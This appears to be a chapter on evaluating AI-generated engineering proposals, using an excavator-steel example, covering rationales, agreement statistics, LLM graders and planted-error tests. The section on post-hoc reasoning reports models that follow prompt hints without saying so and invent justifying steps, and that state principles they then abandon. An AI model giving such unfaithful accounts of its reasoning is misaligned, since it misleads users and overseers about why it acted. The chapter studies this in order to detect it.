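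Zhou and colleagues judged the extra arguments one by one and rated about nine in ten as helpful, meaning correct and relevant, though perhaps not the main reason for the decision. They considered at most 3.2 per cent of all the models' arguments misleading, and could not decide on another 4 to 5 per cent. However, they knew less about each project than its developers did, so some of the arguments they found helpful might have seemed irrelevant to the people who maintained the software.

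Experts can leave an argument out of an answer for reasons unrelated to its merit. Someone replying on a forum writes enough to settle the question and leaves out whatever seems obvious. Two experts can also reject the same option for different reasons. One metallurgist might reject maraging steel for the excavator because of its nickel, and another because few repair shops stock the right welding wire. If the reference answer mentions only the nickel, a grader who marks by matching would penalise the second metallurgist even though the reason given is a good one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a decision usually has no single definitive rationale.

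Still, a true argument can add nothing to the case for a design. One of GPT-4's rationales contained 14 arguments, and some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rationales consisted of remarks such as "increased code complexity" with no explanation of what would become complex. If a rubric gives a mark for every true argument, the longest list will tend to score highest. The grader can instead ask whether the case for the design would be weaker without each argument.

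The models' arguments were also rather one-sided. With the plain prompt, only 16 per cent of the rationales discussed any weakness of the decision. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo claimed that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer's resources more efficiently, but it overlooked the work of converting data to pass it between the processes. It took this work into account when given the step-by-step prompt, which included an instruction to list disadvantages. The human experts were better at drawing on the history of a project. One explained the choice of an operating system partly by the time developers would lose adapting code written for other systems.

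Zhou and colleagues used only decisions that other developers had accepted, so their study doesn't show whether the models would have defended bad ones just as readily. Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues included bad designs, such as machines with overpowered motors, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025). They gave 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for one at the level of a junior engineer and 1 for one at the level of a senior engineer, and counted only the worst of several attempts at each question.

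GPT-4o averaged 0.88 for explaining design choices and 0.63 for weighing trade-offs, but only 0.38 for recognising absurd designs. Three smaller models scored between 0.50 and 0.63 for explanations and between 0.25 and 0.63 for absurd designs. These scores are rough because the test had only 20 questions across five categories, and newer models may do much better. A grader can still easily run a similar test by asking the same model, in a new session, to justify a steel that is clearly wrong for the excavator. If the model's defence is as confident as it was for the original steel and includes no objection, that confidence is little evidence that the original choice was sound.

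### Reasons written after the choice

Zhou and colleagues gave their models the decision, so the models always wrote the reasons afterwards. A model writing its own proposal may also decide first and write its reasons later. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term *post-hoc reasoning* for cases where a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning. For the excavator, a model might choose AISI 4340 because it is the strong steel that appears most often in its training text, then write a paragraph about toughness and cost, even though neither influenced the choice.

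Researchers have tested for this by adding a hint to the prompt that suggests an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models usually gave the suggested answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In one case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model invented several steps of arithmetic that ended in 4. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

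Those models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. But real requests contain hints too. If a customer mentions that the last excavator arm was made from 4340, the model may choose 4340 because of that remark but give its toughness as the reason.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. If a model's stated reasons are its real ones, they should help somebody predict what it will do in a similar case. The researchers gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and recorded each answer and explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

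gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the share with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong predictions in every hundred, a gain of 20 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative but left most of the errors uncorrected.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. That answer alone gave no reason to doubt the principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and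 the women.

It is unclear whether models have any special knowledge of their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for prediction than one written by another model, even a stronger one, which they take as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such sign. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did after training on the same data. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be correct.

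### Changing one requirement

A grader can test a stated reason without settling that dispute or trusting the model's account of itself. The grader changes the thing that supposedly mattered and runs the request again. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a mistake that Google's Gemma 3 model made when explaining code that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused it.

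For the excavator, the grader could change one requirement at a time and look at which steel the model recommends:

| Change to the request | What a metallurgist would expect |
|---|---|
| Remove the welding requirement | The proposed steel becomes a sensible choice |
| Lower the yield strength from 1,400 to 700 MPa | A steel with much less carbon, which is easier to weld |
| Raise the nickel limit from 2 to 20 per cent | Maraging steel becomes worth considering |
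| Change the colour of the paint | The same steel |

Suppose the model recommends the same 0.40 per cent carbon steel for the original request, for a version without the welding requirement, and for a version that needs only half the strength. Then neither welding nor strength seems to have influenced the choice much, even if the model wrote at length about balancing them. If the model instead recommends a steel with much less carbon for the half-strength version, it probably took strength into account.

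Karvonen and colleagues excluded experiments that changed several things at once, because nobody could tell which change had made the difference. The grader should write down the expected result before the test, since almost any answer can seem reasonable afterwards. Some changes should not affect the design. For example, a good designer might keep the same steel if the required strength rose from 1,400 to 1,410 MPa.

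The grader also needs to run each version several times, including the original. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions against treating a single run as definitive, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If the model recommends 0.40 per cent carbon in only six of ten runs of the original request, getting 0.20 per cent once after a change doesn't show that the change caused the difference. The grader needs to read only the recommended composition from each run, so even thirty or forty runs take little reading.

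Asking the model what would change its choice would be quicker, but the answer may be wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model for a change to the case that would reverse its prediction, and tested the changed case in a new session. On the income questions, the prediction reversed 97 per cent of the time when the models could choose any change, but only 36 per cent of the time when they had to give the smallest change that would work. The changes that failed were usually too small.

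The answers that did work were often uninformative. In a similar test on house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million. In 46 per cent of cases it chose the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. A customer would learn equally little from a model that says it would pick a different steel "if the arm needed only 200 MPa".

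These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the precaution takes almost no effort. If a model writes that it would choose 0.20 per cent carbon for a strength of 1,100 MPa, the grader can test two claims separately. A metallurgist can check whether 0.20 per cent would be the better choice at that strength. To find out whether the model would choose it, the grader has to request a strength of 1,100 MPa in a new session, because the first answer could influence the second.

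### When the origin of a reason matters

An engineer might object that people, too, often choose a design by habit or instinct and work out the justification when somebody asks for a report. Fischer and colleagues accept that designers have to reconstruct some of their reasons afterwards, because they make some decisions while drawing and are not conscious of their reasoning. In two university classes on designing a shopping centre, the students recorded their reasons without trouble until they began to draw the buildings in detail. After that, it was practically impossible to get them to continue. In another class, a group of students at the same stage became unable or unwilling to talk to the people documenting their work.

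The engineer could add that whether an argument is good doesn't depend on who made it or when. The proposed steel has a carbon equivalent of 0.85 regardless of who calculates it. If the supplier's data sheet does give the lower-carbon steel only 1,150 MPa, that is a good reason to reject it, even if the model found the data sheet after making its choice. For a customer deciding whether to pay for a test melt, this reply is mostly right. The grader should check the argument itself, and not mark it down because a model may have written it after the choice was made.

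But checking the argument doesn't reveal alternatives the writer never looked for. Someone who starts with an answer tends to search only for support, and every statement in the justification can be true while a better steel goes unmentioned. Graders can guard against this if, before reading the proposal, they list the alternatives they would consider. A metallurgist who had written down "maraging steel" would notice that it was missing.

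Where the reasons came from matters more if the customer plans to use the model again. Suppose the next job is an Arctic crane, which needs toughness in the cold more than strength. If the model chose 4340 for the excavator by weighing the requirements, it has some chance of adapting to the new ones. If it chose 4340 out of familiarity, it may well do so again and give equally convincing reasons why the steel suits the cold.

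## Measuring agreement among experts and with automated graders

When several metallurgists grade the same steel proposals, their scores will differ, and whoever uses the scores needs to know by how much. Researchers measure agreement with several statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same grades.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the graders rarely agree on the cases that matter. Suppose two metallurgists check 100 proposals against a gating criterion that requires a tempering temperature. Each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 83 of the passes and 3 of the fails, so their agreement is 86 per cent. Yet the second metallurgist failed only 3 of the 10 proposals that the first failed.

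Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If both metallurgists passed 90 per cent of the proposals at random, they would both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, and so agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives a pass, the 85 per cent agreement between engineers in *sudo L7* is hard to interpret without knowing their pass rates.

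Kappa suits categorical verdicts, such as pass and fail. It is less suitable for marks from 1 to 5, because it treats graders who give a 5 and a 4 as disagreeing just as much as graders who give a 5 and a 1. Weighted kappa fixes this by counting larger differences more heavily, but researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead for numerical scores.

### The intraclass correlation

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe this statistic as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a set of grades, the variance of interest is the variation that comes from differences between the proposals. The rest comes from the graders. An invented example with three graders and four proposals shows how it works:

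| Proposal | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **2.5** | **3.5** | **3.17** |

Comparing the graders two at a time gives twelve pairs of marks, of which three match exactly, so percentage agreement is only 25 per cent. But all three graders put A first and C last, and most of the mismatches arise because Grader 2 marks more harshly than the others.

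The calculation splits the variation in the scores into three parts. P measures how far the proposals' averages differ, G how far the graders' averages differ, and E the disagreement left over:

- P = 3 × (1.50² + 0.17² + 1.50² + 0.17²) / 3 = 4.56
- G = 4 × (0.33² + 0.67² + 0.33²) / 2 = 1.33
- E = 0.22

The squared numbers are distances from the overall average of 3.17. With k graders and n proposals, three common forms of the intraclass correlation are:

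- Consistency, one grader: (P − E) / (P + (k − 1)E) = 4.33 / 5.00 = 0.87
- Consistency, average of k graders: (P − E) / P = 4.33 / 4.56 = 0.95
- Absolute agreement, one grader: (P − E) / (P + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(G − E)) = 4.33 / 5.83 = 0.74

A grader's general harshness does not affect the consistency forms, but it counts as disagreement in the absolute-agreement form. If Grader 2 added a point to every score, consistency would stay at 0.87 and absolute agreement would rise from 0.74 to 0.90. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms when some graders are systematically harsher, because each gives different information.

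Consistency is enough if every grader scores every proposal and the customer only wants a ranking. Absolute agreement matters if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, Graders 1 and 3 would pass proposal D, but Grader 2 would fail it. Absolute agreement also matters if the graders divide the proposals among themselves, since the proposals given to Grader 2 would be graded more harshly.

The form for the average of three graders gives a higher value because some of their individual errors cancel out. It measures the reliability of the panel's average score, so a customer who plans to hire only one metallurgist should not rely on it. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* quotes a guideline that rates values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent. The same twelve scores could therefore count as moderate,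 good or excellent, depending on the form, so readers need a paper to name the form of the intraclass correlation it reports.

A value can also be negative, although a share of the variance cannot be. It is negative when P is smaller than E, that is, when the proposals' averages differ less than the leftover disagreement alone would normally produce. If two graders gave four proposals the marks (5,1), (1,5), (4,2) and (2,4), every proposal would average 3, P would be zero, and the one-grader form would be −1. Graders rarely want such opposite things, and a negative value more often means that the panel had no measurable agreement and chance pushed the estimate below zero. The form for an average has no lower limit, so a negative value there can look much more alarming than it is.

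### The AlchemyBench panel

Kim and colleagues had eight materials researchers grade recipes for AlchemyBench, a benchmark for predicting how to make materials. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, each wrote recipes for the same ten materials. Each expert compared all 20 recipes with the published ones and scored them from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Grading took 23 minutes per recipe, or about 61 hours in total across the eight experts.

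The published figures are for the average of the whole group, which makes it hard to compare eight experts with three. The Spearman–Brown formula, r₁ = rₖ / (k − (k − 1)rₖ), converts them to the one-grader values in the last two columns:

| Criterion | Average of all eight | Average of the three most confident | One of the eight | One of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
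| Choice of equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Completeness of procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Feasibility of procedure | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The one-grader values are almost identical, at 0.33 and 0.34, so they don't support Kim and colleagues' interpretation of the 0.80 for choice of materials as better consensus in the larger panel. The larger panel's average is steadier simply because it has more people.

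The eight experts had essentially no agreement on whether a laboratory could carry out the recipes. The agreement figure of −0.58 for feasibility looks more extreme than it is, because it corresponds to about −0.05 for a single grader. The lack of agreement is still a bad result, because feasibility is one of the main things anyone would want a specialist to judge. The three most confident experts, however, agreed moderately well.

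Twenty recipes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.70 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and it may be too narrow because it treats the recipes as independent, although they cover only ten materials. The contrast on feasibility is probably too big to be chance, but it is also the most striking of seven contrasts, so a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller one.

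It is also unclear why the three agreed. All were master's students from one institution, working on transparent electrodes, electrospinning and two-dimensional materials. Their average confidence rating was 4.47, while the group that included the panel's only two PhD candidates averaged 1.90. Kim and colleagues suggest that small, confident groups judge complex matters more consistently. But people who share a laboratory may also agree that a recipe is feasible because they have the same equipment and habits in mind. To test these explanations, researchers would need confident graders from several institutions.

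The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the proposals differ in quality. When the same panel checked ten recipes that a model had extracted from papers, the average mark for correctness was 4.7 out of 5, but the intraclass correlation for the eight experts' average was only 0.26. Kim and colleagues attribute the low correlation to some experts being stricter about minor inconsistencies. Another reason is that nearly all the marks were 4 or 5, which left few differences between recipes for the experts to agree on. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration of this effect with grant proposals, where the estimate falls to zero if the proposals are similar in quality, even though the graders agree well enough over the full range. An alloy review should therefore include some bad proposals, or the graders may look less reliable than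 they are.

### How closely grant reviewers agree

Reviewers of research grants do similar work with far more at stake, and they also agree little. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

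*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could give quite different scores. However, Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that all the applications had eventually won funding, some of them only after revision. The reviewers were therefore comparing good applications with excellent ones, and the intraclass correlation tends towards zero in such comparisons.

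Agreement is somewhat better over the full range, but still poor. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation ranged across funders from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the reviewers on an application. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the average to reach 0.75. Agreement among reviewers of journal papers is not much better. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which the average intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17.

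These low values can occur even when the marks differ little. In the Norwegian data, reviews differed from the mean for their application by only 0.57 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) used the same kind of measure for 24,897 European proposals, found a median deviation of 5.4 points out of 100, and described the agreement as good. A 5-point difference could still decide the result when proposals are 3 points apart, though it is harmless when they are 30 points apart.

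Reviewers also agree more often about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 per cent of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but 33 to 35 per cent of the time on the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Graders in GDPval likewise agreed most about the weakest models.

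Grant review is an imperfect comparison for alloy proposals. Grant reviewers have to guess how important a study's results will be, but some questions about an alloy proposal, such as whether oil will cool a thick steel bar fast enough to harden it, can be answered from a handbook. Metallurgists should agree more on those questions than on whether an alloy is promising.

### Vague criteria and real differences of judgement

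Hesselberg and colleagues borrow a classification of unwanted variation in human judgement from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Level noise is a grader's general harshness, like Grader 2's missing point. Pattern noise is a grader's particular reaction to one sort of proposal, as when a metallurgist marks down anything that needs a vacuum furnace. Occasion noise is the difference between a grader's marks for the same proposal on different days.

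Replacing the harsh graders would not have reduced disagreement much among the Norwegian funders' reviewers. Only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, while 24 per cent came from the applications, some of which were harder to agree about. Most of the rest had no identifiable source. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members, possibly because specialists notice more things to disagree about.

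Some disagreement comes from the wording of the rubric. In AlchemyBench, the list of criteria defines completeness as whether the procedure is well organised and logically structured, but the automated grader is told to check whether it includes all the necessary steps in sufficient detail. A neatly organised recipe with no furnace temperature could earn a 5 under the first definition and a 2 under the second. This difference may partly explain why one version of GPT-4o's marks for completeness had almost no correlation (0.05) with the eight experts' average.

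Other disagreements remain no matter how well the criterion is written. Two metallurgists might both know that the excavator steel is at risk of hydrogen cracking. One has seen such parts fail and would never use the steel in wet mud, while the other would accept it with a good coating and regular inspections. If one gives the proposal a 2 and the other a 4, the average of 3 describes neither opinion and hides their disagreement, which is the most useful thing the customer could have learned from the review.

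Rewording the criterion helps tell the two apart. If "suitable for the application" becomes "names the risk of hydrogen cracking and says how to control it", both metallurgists can probably give the same answer. Any remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which the customer should decide.

A rubric can also account for disagreement among experts. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2025), specialists in high-temperature superconductors graded AI answers about their field, where researchers have disagreed for decades. One criterion rewarded answers that presented several viewpoints on questions that divided the specialists. The researchers kept an expert's marks on a question only if that expert had graded all the AI systems on it, so that a harsh grader would lower every system's score instead of putting some at a disadvantage.

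### Calibration, written reasons and adjudication

A calibration round is a trial run in which graders compare their marks and agree on how to apply the rubric. *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma* describes a strict version used to assess medical guidelines. Two trained reviewers scored trial documents and calculated the intraclass correlation between their scores. As long as it was below 0.75, they discussed the items on which they differed most and scored those items again. They also calculated the correlation after the real evaluation.

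People who discuss a document and then score it again will agree more, even if one of them has only given in to the other. For an alloy review, the organisers should therefore measure agreement on proposals that the graders haven't discussed.

Agreement among grant reviewers after a discussion can be misleading. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before their meetings. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels. The discussions brought each panel to a shared view but did not bring the panels closer to one another, so an organiser who saw only one panel would have thought the meeting a success.

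Graders should write down their scores and reasons before they talk. Two graders may both fail a proposal, one because it gives no tempering temperature and the other because the oil won't harden a bar that thick. An agreement statistic would count this as a match. Two others may give scores of 2 and 4 for identical reasons, and so differ only in how severely they mark. If the written reasons show that a grader missed the tempering temperature on page six, the grader can correct the score without debate.

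A third specialist adjudicates any remaining disagreements after reading the proposal and both graders' reasons. The adjudicator settles questions of fact, such as whether the proposal states the temperature, and can record both views on questions of professional judgement. The original scores should stay in the record, because agreement calculated from adjudicated scores would be nearly perfect once the disagreements had been resolved.

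Adjudication need not take long. Pina and colleagues found that at least one of the three raters disagreed with the others on about 14 per cent of the European proposals they studied, and even then the final consensus score was usually close to the average of the three original scores. Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, propose using the intraclass correlation to identify proposals with unusually large disagreements between raters, so that a committee can focus on them.

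### What automated graders have matched

Kim and colleagues also tried language models as graders. Four models' overall scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.45 to 0.80. Programs that measure how many words or phrases a recipe shares with the published one did much worse, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.06. This is unsurprising, because changing 300 °C to 800 °C alters only one number in a recipe but could ruin the material.

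The ranking of the automated graders depended on which experts they were compared with. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.80 with the three confident experts but 0.61 with all eight. The November version had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75, respectively. The researchers chose the August version for the benchmark.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that disagreement among experts limits how well any automated grader can appear to do. In standard measurement theory, a grader's expected correlation with a panel's average score is at most the square root of that average's reliability. For the overall score in AlchemyBench, this limit is √0.68, or 0.82, for all eight experts and √0.75, or 0.87, for the three. Correlations of 0.75 and 0.80 are close to these limits.

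The same calculation makes the result for feasibility look worse. The November version's feasibility marks had a correlation of −0.04 with the experts' marks, whether the standard was all eight experts or only the three confident ones. The result for all eight means little, because they had no common opinion to match. But the three confident experts had a reliability of 0.70, which would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.84. The model's overall marks followed the experts' fairly well, while its feasibility marks did not follow theirs at all. These models are old, and newer ones may judge feasibility better, but a good correlation for the total score would not show that they do.

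### A generous grader in a field experiment

Correlation also ignores whether a grader's scores are too high or too low overall. A grader who gives every proposal two points too many can correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass proposals the experts would fail. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The employees used Microsoft's Copilot to write plans for adopting AI and replies to people worried about it. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents, and eight trained people, working in pairs, graded a sample of them.

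On the 61 documents that both people in a pair had marked completely, the model's scores averaged 15.6 and the human scores 10.7, out of a maximum of 20 or 22. The model ranked the plans much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but agreed less with them on the replies, at 0.58. It gave full marks to 68 per cent of all the replies, so its scores could not distinguish between most of them.

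Weighted kappa between the model and the human graders was −0.40 for one member of each pair and −0.21 for the other. These exact figures deserve some suspicion, because generous grading should pull weighted kappa towards zero but not below it when the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The human graders also did not agree well with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.21, which Farach and colleagues partly attribute to an ambiguous rubric.

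The experiment mainly compared two ways of working with AI, and the model's grades were about equally lenient for both groups. Such a grader can still be useful for comparing groups, but not for applying a pass mark set by a human panel.

The model also tended to give longer plans higher scores (the rank correlation between word count and score was 0.65). One group's plans averaged 740 words and the other's 454, and adjusting for length reduced the difference between the groups' scores by a third. The longer plans may have been better, but an automated grader that rewards length would also reward padding, such as three extra paragraphs about sustainability in an alloy proposal. The model's scores also varied between runs. In three runs at a setting meant to minimise randomness, it gave the same score every time to only 53 per cent of the plans.

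A second model would not have revealed the generous grading. GPT-4o graded 176 of the documents, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of GPT-4o-mini. *Hierarchical Deep Research for Physically Grounded System-Level Materials Design* (Ding, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used five models to judge reports on materials design, and the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.96. A human expert compared pairs of reports on 16 topics and agreed with the models on only 10. Some of the disagreement may be due to the expert's caution, because the expert declined to pick a winner on four topics, which the models almost never did.

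Models trained on much the same text can miss the same flaws. In *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate alloys and measured their accuracy against the average scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. If those two overlooked a missing holding time, a small model that also overlooked it would count as accurate. The study usefully shows that a cheap model can imitate expensive ones, but it doesn't show that a metallurgist would be satisfied with any of their evaluations.

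### Testing with planted errors

An automated grader can match human experts on average and still miss every serious fault if serious faults are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, 95 are sound, and an expert and an automated grader agree on the mark for each of them: 38 get a 3, 19 get a 4 and 38 get a 5. The other five proposals omit the tempering temperature. The expert gives each of them a 1, but the automated grader misses the omission and gives each a 4.

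| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert's average mark | 3.85 |
| Automated grader's average mark | 4.00 |
| Identical marks | 95% |
| Correlation | 0.80 |
| Proposals with the fault that the automated grader caught | 0 of 5 |

The correlation equals the best result in AlchemyBench, and the averages differ by only 0.15. But the automated grader passed every proposal, including the five unusable ones, which would have gone to the foundry based on its grades. If both graders had given only a pass or a fail, kappa would therefore have been zero.

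Planting errors tests for this directly. A metallurgist takes proposals that specialists have checked and changes one thing in a copy of each. The graders then receive a mixture of altered and unaltered proposals without knowing which are which. The changes might look like this:

| Type of change | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | "Temper twice at 300 °C, two hours each" | "Temper twice, two hours each" |
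| Contradiction | "Preheat before welding" | "Weld without preheating" |
| Wrong unit | "0.40 per cent carbon by weight" | "0.40 atomic per cent carbon" |
| Missing source | "1,450 MPa, measured in a bar as thick as the arm" | "1,450 MPa" |
| Harmless change | "Let the bar cool in air" | "Cool the bar in air" |

The metallurgist has to change every mention of the fact, or a leftover figure will expose the error. The altered copy should also be about as long and as well written as the original. No grader should see both versions close together, since comparing them would reveal the change.

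The organisers then count how many faults each grader catches and how many sound proposals it fails. They need both numbers, because a grader that failed everything would catch every fault. The harmless changes show whether a grader is reacting to the fault or to signs of editing. A fail should count as a catch only if the grader names the planted fault. For example, it shouldn't count if an automated grader fails the proposal with no tempering temperature because "the discussion of cost is thin".

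Human specialists should take the same test. If they catch 14 of 20 faults and the automated grader catches 18, it would be unreasonable to reject the automated grader for missing two. But 20 faults give only a rough estimate. A grader that catches 18 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent, and one that catches all 20 might still miss one fault in seven. To be fairly sure that a grader misses fewer than one fault in a hundred, the organisers would need it to catch all of about 300 planted faults. Planting that many is a lot of work for a metallurgist, though a program can make some of the simpler changes, such as deleting a temperature, for a specialist to check.

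The method's main weakness is that somebody has to think of the faults. Deleting a temperature is easy, but altering a proposal so that it overlooks hydrogen cracking takes more skill, and nobody can deliberately plant a fault that involves a danger the profession hasn't recognised yet. Faults from real proposals that specialists have rejected make a better test than invented ones. The organisers should keep the altered proposals private and replace them regularly, or later models may learn them in training.

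The results are most useful when the organisers report them separately for each type of fault. An automated grader might catch nearly every missing temperature but only half of the strengths quoted for a bar of the wrong thickness. The organisers could then let it check for missing temperatures, leaving a metallurgist more time to check where each strength came from.

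## Comparing grades with what happens when the proposal is carried out

Planted errors test graders only on faults that somebody already knows about. Five metallurgists who have never seen a thick bar of a new steel quenched may all assume that it hardens to the centre, and their marks will agree closely. If a foundry then quenches a bar, cuts it in half and finds a soft core, all five were wrong. Agreement shows that graders apply the same knowledge in the same way. Somebody has to carry out at least part of the proposal to check whether that knowledge is correct.

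### Simulating, measuring and building

The cheapest way to test the excavator steel is to simulate it. An engineer enters the composition, the thickness of the arm and the type of oil, and a program calculates how fast the centre cools and how hard it becomes. EngDesign also scored its designs by simulation, and a computer can test hundreds of them in a day. But a simulation includes only the effects its programmers put in, so one that models cooling won't show that hydrogen from wet mud can crack the steel.

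Measuring a proposed steel costs more than grading the proposal. The foundry melts a small batch and heat-treats a bar, and a laboratory measures its yield strength. The result for that bar doesn't depend on what the graders or the program expected, but an arm four times as thick may be weaker. The most convincing test, and the slowest, is to weld a finished arm onto an excavator and use it for several winters. Few customers would wait that long before choosing a steel.

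### Research ideas before and after the experiments

One of the few large comparisons of grades with results comes from AI research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with ideas that reviewers had scored in an earlier study. Human experts had written some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Each idea was a new way of prompting a language model, for example to reduce social bias or improve answers in several languages.

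Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics they preferred, and randomly assigned each researcher an idea without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each, and wrote up their results in short papers. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, because a good researcher could otherwise have replaced a bad idea with a better one. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind, with four or five assigned to each project.

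The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each idea counted once. There were only 43 ideas and they varied a lot in quality, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas' lead was significant on every criterion except novelty. But several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about human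 ideas in general, so counting each idea once is safer.

The clearest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four criteria after the experiments. On effectiveness, which reviewers had to predict beforehand but could judge from the results afterwards, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind, a swing of 1.83 points (p = 0.003). The swing was significant because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

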